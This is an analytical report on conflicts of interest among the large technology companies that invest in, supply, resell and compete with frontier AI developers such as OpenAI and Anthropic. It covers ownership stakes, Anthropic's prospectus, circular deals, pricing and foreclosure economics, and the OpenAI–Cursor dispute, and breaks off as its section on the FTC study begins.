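# Companies that invest in, compete with and set standards for frontier AI developers: the conflicts of interest and the attempts to contain them

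## The companies and their overlapping roles

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Training at that level costs more than a young company can earn. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have therefore taken much of their money and computing power from a few far larger technology companies that also build AI models. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, rents data-centre capacity to it and competes with it. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and supply its chips. They also sell Claude to their own customers alongside their competing models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini.

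A company has a conflict of interest when it could gain in one role by neglecting a duty it has in another. For example, a data-centre operator that runs short of chips has to decide whether to make its own research teams wait, or a rival it partly owns, or a rival in which it owns nothing. Being in that position is not unlawful, and the arrangements that lead to it often make commercial sense because few companies could build everything themselves. But whoever has to wait has reason to ask how the operator decided.

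### Five roles

A *model builder* trains AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are known mainly for this, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI are also model builders. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists all of them among the 36 model providers it uses as the starting point for its map of the industry.

An *investor* supplies capital in return for shares or a promise of repayment. A pension fund that buys shares in a developer wants only a return. A strategic investor has its own business that depends on the company it funds, as a supplier, customer or competitor. Nearly all the investors in this report are strategic. They hold minority stakes, meaning less than half of the shares, with or without voting rights. Much of their money was invested through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares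 on agreed terms.

A *supplier of computing power* provides the machines on which developers train and run their models. Most suppliers here are cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centres: Amazon through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google through Google Cloud and Microsoft through Azure. Chip companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, sell to the cloud providers and sometimes directly to developers.

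A *reseller* sells another company's model on its own platform. A business with an Amazon account can buy Claude through it. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

The last role is *participant in rule-making*. AI companies send engineers to standards bodies, where participants agree on technical specifications that others then follow. The companies comment on draft laws, pay for some of the tests buyers use to compare models, and advise governments that are also their customers. Most people who understand frontier models in detail work for the companies that make them, so a rule-maker that excluded those companies would lose much of the expertise along with the bias. Cen and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, among the worries that led them to map the industry.

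One map shows organisations as points and their relationships as links. Software drew it from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, and it covers about 9,700 organisations. Where one company supplies another, the link points from the "upstream" supplier to the "downstream" recipient. Some chains of links lead back to the company where they began, so no company in the loop is simply upstream or downstream of the others. For example, Anthropic needs Amazon's chips, while Amazon sells Anthropic's models and owns shares in Anthropic.

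### Who holds what in December 2026

Microsoft has the oldest of these ties. It put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and was for years the only company allowed to host OpenAI's models. The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again on 27 April 2026, and the April terms are current. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* reports that OpenAI may now serve customers through any cloud, and that Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. It also reports that Microsoft will stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap.

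Neither company has confirmed the size of that share. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts it at 20%, citing a person familiar with the matter, and reports that it covers what OpenAI earns on rival clouds. If it does, Microsoft makes money when Amazon sells OpenAI's models. The same agreement removed the "AGI clause", under which Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built a system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

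Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the decline, but the most likely cause is that OpenAI issued new shares to new investors. In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

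The April terms mattered most to Amazon, which had struck a $50 billion deal with OpenAI in February while Microsoft still held exclusive rights. Amazon has since paid the whole sum and holds roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relies on a *Financial Times* report of 31 July. The percentage comes only from the *Financial Times*. Amazon's participation in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026 is better documented, and Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* also lists Nvidia and Microsoft as participants.

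All three also own part of Anthropic. Amazon has been investing since 2023. Nvidia and Microsoft bought shares in a $26 billion private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering, that Anthropic arranged alongside its stock-market listing in November. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* lists the amounts: $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. TSMC's board also approved up to $500 million for OpenAI. Google is the only large cloud company that Verdict does not name as an OpenAI investor.

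SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX that is still often called xAI, competes with Anthropic and also rents computing power to it. There are no reports that it owns Anthropic shares.

| Company and developer | Money invested | Economic stake | Votes | Computing contracts | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $1bn in 2019, more since | 24% (September 2026) | Gave up control in October 2025 | OpenAI to buy a further $250bn of Azure | Yes |
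| Amazon in OpenAI | $50bn | Roughly 5% | – | OpenAI free to sell through AWS since April 2026 | Nova |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | Part of the $122bn round | – | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18bn, up to $15bn more | 14.6%; 23.6% if all notes convert | None | At least $110bn to April 2036 | Nova |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33bn | 13.4% | None | At least $121.3bn to July 2033 | Gemini |
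| Microsoft in Anthropic | $1bn in the placement | About 0.1% from the placement alone | None on those shares | $44.9bn | Yes |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | $10bn in the placement | About 0.9% from the placement alone | None on those shares | Up to $86bn for Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from two smaller clouds | Yes |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | None reported | None reported | – | Up to $120.5bn | Grok |

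A dash means that neither filings nor press accounts give the term. The percentages for Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic were calculated by dividing the amount each paid by Anthropic's value of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form includes a prospectus describing the company's contracts, owners and risks. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, amended the form in November and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, with an offer price of $83. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The filing is the fullest public account of how a frontier developer deals with companies that fund it,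 supply it and compete with it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes share classes with different voting rights. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares carry the same economic rights but no votes. They belong mainly to "strategic business partners" and convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares. Amazon also has no board seat or observer, NDTV Profit reports from the filing. Any influence the two companies have must therefore come through contracts and money.

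Press figures for the companies' stakes differ widely because they come from different dates and are based on different totals. The same is true, though less so, of figures for Anthropic's spending commitments.

| Document | Amazon's stake | Google's stake | Owed to Google | Owed to Amazon | Owed to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft prospectus, October | – | – | $111bn | $110bn | $31bn |
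| S-1 of 26 October | About 9%, fully diluted | At least 6.6%, fully diluted | $114.5bn | $110bn | $44.9bn |
| Amendment of 17 November | 14.7% of shares after the listing | 13.7% of shares after the listing | – | – | – |
| Final prospectus | 14.6% of shares after the listing | 13.4% of shares after the listing | $121.3bn | $110bn | – |

The newsletter thezvi quotes the draft figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. The 26 October figures come from *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), for which the Bloomberg reporters calculated the stakes themselves. *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* (Asianet Newsable) covers the November amendment, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the final version.

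"Fully diluted" means that the total includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and others have a right to receive. The November percentages count only existing shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the shares outstanding after the listing, but about 11% of the roughly 18 billion shares implied by a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion. The rise from 9% to nearly 15% in three weeks is therefore partly due to the change of denominator and partly due to Amazon turning some of its notes into shares for the listing. The last drop, from 14.7% to 14.6%, came after Anthropic enlarged the offering from 825 million to about 980 million shares.

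Amazon owns 14.6%, although its notes convert only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon may waive but chose not to. The contract probably measures the cap against a wider count of shares than the prospectus uses for ownership. Google has a cap of 14.99%, which it can also waive.

Most of Amazon's gain comes from its convertible notes. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts their conversion prices at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. At the $83 offer price, each dollar Amazon lent on the earlier terms buys shares worth nearly $40, and each dollar on the later terms buys shares worth about $16. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would hold 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. That figure is a better measure of Amazon's financial exposure to Anthropic than the 14.6%, because even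 an unconverted note convertible at $5.05 rises with the share price almost exactly as a share does.

Sources disagree on how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. NDTV Profit counts $13 billion since 2023, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives $18 billion, citing Amazon's own quarterly report. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) lists payments of $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, plus a promise of up to $20 billion more. Alba and colleagues put the outstanding promise at $15 billion, so the higher total seems to include a first $5 billion from that promise. Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing and added $10 billion in the placement, which used half of the $20 billion it still had on offer.

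Anthropic, in turn, has committed to spend a minimum of about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, both "regardless of actual usage", Lichtenberg reports. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, and it can leave the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach. Alba and colleagues also list the SpaceXAI contract and $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments of all kinds at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

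Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies for sales. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was 44%, which implies roughly 40% in the third quarter, so the dependence may have begun to ease. Anthropic's fees to resale partners, which include the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a very low base. Its sales through the clouds in those six months were about $7.8 billion, so if nearly all the fees went to the clouds, they kept around a third of what customers paid.

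In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the three companies its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and concedes that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. But Anthropic is more specific than legal habit requires when it warns that the cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, with its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, fits that description, and so does Microsoft.

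### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier puts money into a customer, which spends money with the supplier. Anthropic's contract with Broadcom is a clear example. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the contracts that Anthropic attached to its S-1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chip equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of those fees with notes, a form of debt, and the agreement forbids Broadcom to pay out any part of the notes in cash. In effect, Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent that Anthropic owes it. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, compounded quarterly. At 9%, $1 billion of rent settled this way would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

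In other deals, the link between investment and purchases is looser. Amazon will release its remaining $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, and Google has linked some of its funding to performance targets. AMD committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, a customer for its chips. A few weeks later, AMD made its largest dollar borrowing, according to *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia buys Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda.

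Sales of this kind are a weaker sign of demand than ordinary sales, because the seller helped to pay for them. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue, and at the end of that quarter OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for earlier business. Microsoft does not say how much of the $10 billion was cloud rental and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI can pay for cloud rental with money from investors, including Microsoft, whereas the sales income ultimately comes from people who pay for ChatGPT and similar products.

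A supplier that invests in its customer is also exposed to that customer's failure in several ways. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer, the money OpenAI owed it and the value of its OpenAI shares.

The stronger accusation is that circular deals create artificial revenue by passing the same dollars back and forth, which makes both sides look bigger. Anthropic's cash figures are evidence against this. According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so most of the investors' money had not gone back to suppliers or anywhere else. Anthropic also had $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Although 44% of that came through cloud companies, they were billing their own customers for it.

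Anthropic's purchase commitments are far too large for its investors' money to cover. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion from it. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, more than six times everything it had raised by June. The $69.8 billion due within a year is close to four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can pay at that rate from its cash for a year or two, but after that it needs customers or new investors on a scale that nobody has yet seen. So the loop between Anthropic and its suppliers looks less like faked sales than like a very large shared bet on growth, partly funded by the suppliers.

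Anthropic's strategic investors also book increases in its value as profit. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, most of it from Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on a private holding. Cen and colleagues point out that some circular dealings between companies are signs of a healthy industry, while others may inflate market value, as when a few companies invest in one another in turn. The November placement is a poor example of the second kind because its seven buyers paid the same price as the public. Earlier funding rounds had no public price for comparison.

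Knowing whether Anthropic pays its investors the market rate for computing power would settle much of the argument. If it pays more, part of the investment is a hidden rebate to the supplier. If it pays less, the supplier is subsidising Anthropic over the other developers that rent from it. In the contracts it published, Anthropic blacked out the per-unit chip prices, the revenue targets that trigger Google's funding and the capacity levels that trigger Amazon's. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material.

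## How a stake in a rival changes what the investor wants

When a customer switches from Claude to Nova, Amazon wins a sale, but its Anthropic shares lose a little value. A competitor that owned no shares would only have the gain to consider. Economists usually work out how much the loss matters with a method from *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000). The paper distinguishes the financial interest a shareholding can bring, which is a claim on profits, from the control it can bring, which is a say in decisions. Amazon and Google have a large financial interest in Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes.

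### Prices

Suppose an investor sells AI models and also owns a voteless share *b* of a rival developer. It cannot set the rival's prices. When it sets its own, it has two sources of income to consider, so it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

own profit + *b* × rival's profit

The rival's profit matters more to the investor the more often the two companies compete for the same customers. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio *D*, the share of one firm's lost sales that goes to a given rival. The ratio also applies to sales gained, so if *D* is 0.3, three of every ten customers the investor wins by cutting its price come from the rival. The remaining quantity is the rival's margin *m*, the part of its price left after the cost of serving the customer.

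Suppose the investor owns 14% of its rival (*b* = 0.14), which is close to Amazon's and Google's real stakes in Anthropic, and both companies charge $100 for the same work. If the investor wins a sale by cutting its price slightly, there is a 30% chance (*D* = 0.3) that the sale would otherwise have gone to the rival, which would have made $50 on it (*m* = 0.5). On average, winning the sale therefore costs the investor 0.14 × 0.3 × $50 = $2.10 through its shares, or 2.1% of the price.

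The general formula comes from asking at what price the investor can no longer raise the sum above. If *p* is its price, *c* its cost per sale, *q* its number of sales and *s* the number of sales it loses when it raises the price by a dollar, that price satisfies

*p* − *c* − *b* × *D* × (rival's price − rival's cost) = *q* / *s*

The term with *b* adds to *c*, so the stake affects the investor in the same way as a higher cost. When prices are equal, the extra cost as a fraction of the price is *b* × *D* × *m*. Companies often pass on only part of a cost increase. If demand falls linearly as the price rises and no other company changes its prices, the investor passes on half, so the $2.10 would raise its price by about $1.

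In a full merger, *b* is 1 and the cost is $15 per sale, or 15% of the price. The merged company would also have a reason to raise the rival's prices, and it could do so, while an investor without votes could not. A 14% stake without votes is therefore much less harmful to customers than a merger.

Voting control can make a small stake in a rival worse for customers than a complete merger, as Salop and O'Brien showed. Suppose the investor owned the same 14% but could dictate the rival's prices. Each $100 sale by the rival would earn the investor $7 through its shares but cost it $15 in lost profit on its own product, so the investor would prefer the rival not to make the sale. A full owner would have less reason to discourage the rival's sales because it would keep all the profit on them.

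A commercial contract can matter as much as the shares. Suppose the investor also resells the rival's model for a 20% fee and handles a third of the rival's sales. Then each sale the investor wins costs it, on average, another 0.3 × ⅓ × $20 = $2 in lost fees. The 20% fee is a guess, but a reasonable one. Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. The rate may have been about twice as high in the first half of 2026. A third of sales is probably too much for any one cloud company, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft together handled 48% in that period. If each handled 16% and kept 35 cents per dollar, the lost fees would be about $1.70, close to the $2 estimate.

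The average also covers very different customers. A customer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic pays Amazon no fee, so Amazon loses none by winning that customer for Nova. If every customer Amazon won from Claude had been buying through Amazon, the lost fees would be $6 per sale, nearly three times the cost of the stake.

The investor may also rent computing power to the rival. If the investor makes $15 on that rental for every $100 of the rival's revenue, each sale the investor wins costs it another $4.50. But until Anthropic spends more than the minimums it has promised Amazon and Google, a lost Claude sale doesn't reduce their rental income, so they don't lose the $4.50.

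Microsoft has more reason than Amazon to be careful about winning customers from its partner. With the same assumed *D* and *m*, each sale Microsoft makes costs it $3.60 through its 24% stake in OpenAI. Its reported 20% share of OpenAI's revenue adds $6, for a total of $9.60, compared with $15 in a full merger. The $6 is an upper limit because the agreement caps OpenAI's total payments. If OpenAI will reach the cap anyway, a lost sale only delays its payments to Microsoft.

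These calculations treat the investor's share of the rival's profit as if it were cash. Amazon's gains on Anthropic have so far come from the rising value of its holding. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, so the offer price valued the company at about 22 times annual revenue at that rate. If investors pay more for a dollar of Anthropic's profit than for a dollar of Amazon's, these calculations understate the stake's influence on Amazon.

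The stake may also influence Amazon less than the formula implies. The formula treats Amazon as one person, but the employees who price Nova may have sales targets for Nova and no reason to care about the Anthropic shares. Outsiders cannot tell which of these corrections is larger.

A stake in a rival slightly weakens the investor's reasons to cut prices and to spend on research, because the investor gains less from a sale it wins from a company it partly owns. For the same reason, a stake reduces the temptation to undercut the rival, which can help competitors keep prices high without a formal agreement. Economists have shown this in models of repeated price competition. The wider claim that stakes in rivals weaken competition has some empirical support, but much less than theoretical support.

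### When cutting off a rival pays

An investor that supplies its rival could harm it more directly through foreclosure, which means cutting a rival off from an input or sales channel it needs, or giving it worse terms. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to rent machines to a developer in the hope that the developer's customers would move to the provider's own model.

Suppose the cut-off costs the rival $100 of revenue. The investor gains the share of those sales that comes to it, multiplied by its own margin. In return, it loses its profit on renting machines to the rival, its fees from reselling the rival's model, and part of the value of its shares. The cut-off pays only if

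*D* × own margin > lost cloud margin + lost resale fees + *b* × rival's margin

with every term measured per dollar of the rival's lost revenue. The diversion ratio here is the share of the *rival's* lost customers who go to the investor, which may differ from the share in the pricing example. For simplicity, the illustration below uses 0.3 for both. It also assumes that the investor's own margin is 0.5, that it makes $15 on computing power for each $100 of the rival's revenue, and that the other figures are as before.

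| Case | Gain | Lost cloud margin | Lost resale fees | Lost share value | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $15.00 | $15.00 | $6.67 | $7.00 | $28.67 |
| Stake of 23.6% instead of 14% | $15.00 | $15.00 | $6.67 | $11.80 | $33.47 |
| No stake | $15.00 | $15.00 | $6.67 | – | $21.67 |
| No stake and no resale | $15.00 | $15.00 | – | – | $15.00 |
| Investor rents the freed machines to someone else | $15.00 | – | $6.67 | $7.00 | $13.67 |
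| Same, with no stake | $15.00 | – | $6.67 | – | $6.67 |

Under the starting assumptions, the investor would lose almost twice as much as it gained by cutting off the rival's supply. A cut-off would be profitable only if more than 57% of the rival's lost customers switched to the investor. The stake makes the investor compete less hard on price and also gives it a reason to keep supplying the rival. But the stake is not the main reason to keep supplying in this example, because the investor would lose money on a cut-off even if it owned no shares.

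The cloud margin matters most and is the hardest figure to check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That is about $55 for every $100 of revenue, so a supplier profit of $15 on that $55 implies a margin of 27%. This seems plausible for a cloud business, but the suppliers do not publish what they earn on Anthropic's contracts.

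When chips are scarce, the supplier may lose none of this margin, because a cloud provider that refuses to serve one developer can rent the same machines to another or give them to its own research teams. The gain from the cut-off is then slightly larger than the loss, and without the stake it would be more than double. So the stake matters most during a shortage. Shortages do occur. According to Alba and colleagues, Anthropic says in its prospectus that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand for chips.

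The table leaves out several effects of a cut-off, most of which make it less attractive. A cut-off could count as a material breach and free Anthropic from its $110 billion commitment to Amazon. Other customers would wonder whether Amazon might do the same to them. In favor of a cut-off, the investor might gain over many years by weakening a competitor before it grew too large to weaken.

Harming the rival in a smaller way is less risky. Alba and colleagues report that Anthropic also warns that the cloud companies could favour their own AI models, for example when a platform sells both. If a platform steers a customer away from $100 of the rival's services, it loses its $20 fee and $7 of share value, but it keeps its rental income if the rival is paying only the agreed minimum. Steering is then profitable if more than 54% of the customers it steers away choose the platform's own model. That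 could easily happen, because these customers already have an account there and may pick another model from the same list. If the rival's spending is above the minimum, the platform also loses $15 of rental profit and the threshold rises to 84%.

Minimum payments guarantee the supplier's income, which makes it more willing to build data centres for the developer, but they also remove one of the supplier's reasons to care whether the developer's sales fall.

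### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute over the coding tool Cursor is roughly comparable to the model. Cursor lets developers write software with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in a deal that closed in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. The purchase meant that OpenAI was supplying models for a direct competitor's product.

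On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract on 12 November and would not supply future models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said its reason was a lack of trust, not competition. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, which helps to explain why OpenAI acted within weeks of the purchase.

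The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) instead described the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive tool. It also noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. The planned cut-off would therefore have left OpenAI with some of the sales and Cursor with some of the users.

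OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended the deadline on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and sets stricter limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

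The protection for outputs suggests that trust and competition were hard to separate in this dispute. A company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, and SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor. If OpenAI feared that its answers would be used in that training, it was worried about helping a competitor as well as about broken contracts.

OpenAI's reason for changing its mind is unclear. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it lists its shares and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic stresses that these are unconfirmed. If the guess about revenue is right, the deciding factor was the equivalent of the cloud margin in the table, the supplier's profit on what it sells to its rival.

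The episode fits the foreclosure test only loosely. OpenAI was the supplier that threatened to cut Cursor off, and none of these accounts mentions a stake it would have damaged by doing so. But OpenAI had already sold to Cursor for nearly four years, including a period when it was also selling Codex. Cursor's owner changed in August, and the formula does not include who owns the customer. SpaceXAI is a counterexample to any simple rule, since it rents computing power to Anthropic without any reported stake in it. Clubic puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month, which may be enough for SpaceXAI to keep supplying a rival.

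### Evidence from other industries

The best-known test of these ideas comes from airlines and concerns common ownership, in which an outside investor, usually a large fund manager, owns shares in several competitors. Google's stake in Anthropic is instead partial ownership, in which one competitor owns shares in another. Common ownership could raise prices if managers take account of what their shareholders own elsewhere.

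In a 2015 working paper, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used the framework of Salop and O'Brien to study airline fares. They concluded that fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had more shareholders in common.

To compare routes, the researchers needed a measure of common ownership on each one. Competition economists normally measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Salop and O'Brien's modified version adds points for shareholdings. When a company with 30% of a market has a non-voting 14% stake in a competitor with 20%, this adds 0.14 × 30 × 20 = 84 points. A full merger between the two would add 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200. Common ownership needs a longer formula, because the points added also depend on how much influence each shareholder has over each company's managers.

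That influence is hard to measure. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), an economist's slides for a lawyers' seminar, explains that the theory is well understood, but "we do not know very well how to measure control". A fund with 6% of an airline might have 6% of the influence over its managers, much more if the other shareholders are small and scattered, or none if it never discusses fares. Each assumption gives a different index for the same route.

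Another difficulty is that the index is calculated partly from market shares, which depend on fares. An airline that offers better service may gain passengers and charge more, which would change both the index and fares even if common ownership had no effect. A link between the index and fares is therefore not proof that one causes the other.

O'Brien, one of the two economists who built the framework, later criticized how others had used it. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), he argues that the empirical work behind the policy debate "is not well tethered to economic theory" and that people have misunderstood it as a result. He stresses that economists know little about how ownership turns into control. He also raises the case of funds with holdings in many industries. Such a fund might gain from higher air fares through its airline shares but lose through its shares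 in every company whose employees fly.

Nvidia is in a similar position in AI. It owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it earns far more from selling chips, and developers need more chips when low prices lead customers to use more AI. Nvidia therefore probably gains more from cheap models than from less competition between the two developers, although it would lose if a price war bankrupted one of its customers.

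The dispute about control is less relevant to Amazon and Google. Amazon itself owns the Anthropic shares and its managers set the price of Nova, so there is no gap between owner and manager like the one that complicates the airline research. The uncertainty is instead about what share of Claude's lost customers would choose Nova or Gemini. Nobody outside these companies knows that share, and without it the 2.1% could be close to zero or several times larger. The airline study cannot supply it, even if its findings are right.

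Control does matter for Anthropic's own prices. Amazon owns parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might prefer that the two not undercut each other. But it has no votes or board seat at Anthropic, and so no formal way to influence Anthropic's prices. In Salop and O'Brien's framework, a shareholder with no control over a company has no effect on that company's prices.

### Capital and independence

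The case for these investments starts from the cost of training. At a conference in May 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a model then cost about $100 million to train and that he expected the figure to reach $100 billion, PYMNTS reported. If only strategic investors were willing to provide money on that scale, the alternative to slightly weaker competition would be a market with fewer companies. Customers would be better off with the weaker competition, because a small increase in the price of Nova would hurt them far less than not having Claude.

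That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's listing raised more than three times as much from the public as the placement did from strategic investors, so it can evidently find money elsewhere. Chips, data centres and salespeople are harder for it to find, and strategic investors are valuable partly because they can supply them. Reuters notes that Anthropic presents its cloud partnerships as an advantage because they bring it customers who already use those platforms. But a cloud company can rent out machines and resell a model without owning shares in the developer. Microsoft did both for Anthropic with a stake of about 0.1%.

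The other argument is that a developer with several backers depends less on each of them. Amodei made this case in 2024, contrasting Anthropic's two large investors with OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. The foreclosure test supports him, because a credible alternative makes a cut-off much less attractive to an investor. Suppose Amazon cut off Anthropic's access to machines that generated $100 of its revenue, and Anthropic moved half of that work to Google. Amazon's gain would fall from $15 to $7.50, but it would still lose all $15 of its rental profit. Its losses in fees and share value would also halve, leaving a total loss of about $22.

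OpenAI has since taken the same route by bringing in Amazon and Nvidia.

But having other providers protects Anthropic only if it can switch quickly. It concedes in its prospectus that moving its work to them would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of computing power less efficient, Alba and colleagues report. Its contracts protect it by obliging suppliers to deliver, but they also commit it to minimum purchases, so it cannot stop paying one supplier in order to pay another.

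Having several backers also doesn't restore price competition, and may weaken it. A second investor has its own reason to compete less hard against Anthropic, so in the example the extra $2.10 per sale applies to both Nova and Gemini. If Amazon raises its price a little, Google has more room to raise its own, and customers who might have played the two off against each other pay for some of Anthropic's independence through higher prices.

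## What investors and suppliers learn about the developers they fund

An investor without votes may know a rival's prices even though it cannot set them. Amazon rents machines to Anthropic, bills customers who buy Claude through AWS and designs some of the chips that Anthropic uses. In each role, Amazon's staff learn things that a competitor with no ties to Anthropic would have to guess. Some of this information would be useful to the people who build Amazon's own Nova models.

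Amazon's stake in its rival Anthropic does little to discourage it from using what it learns about the company. If using that information moved $1 billion of value from Anthropic to Amazon's own AI business, Amazon would lose $146 million on its 14.6% stake and gain $854 million overall. The risk that a breach of contract would free Anthropic from its spending commitment is a stronger restraint.

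### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Most of what the public knows about these flows of information comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. The FTC announced in January 2024 that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

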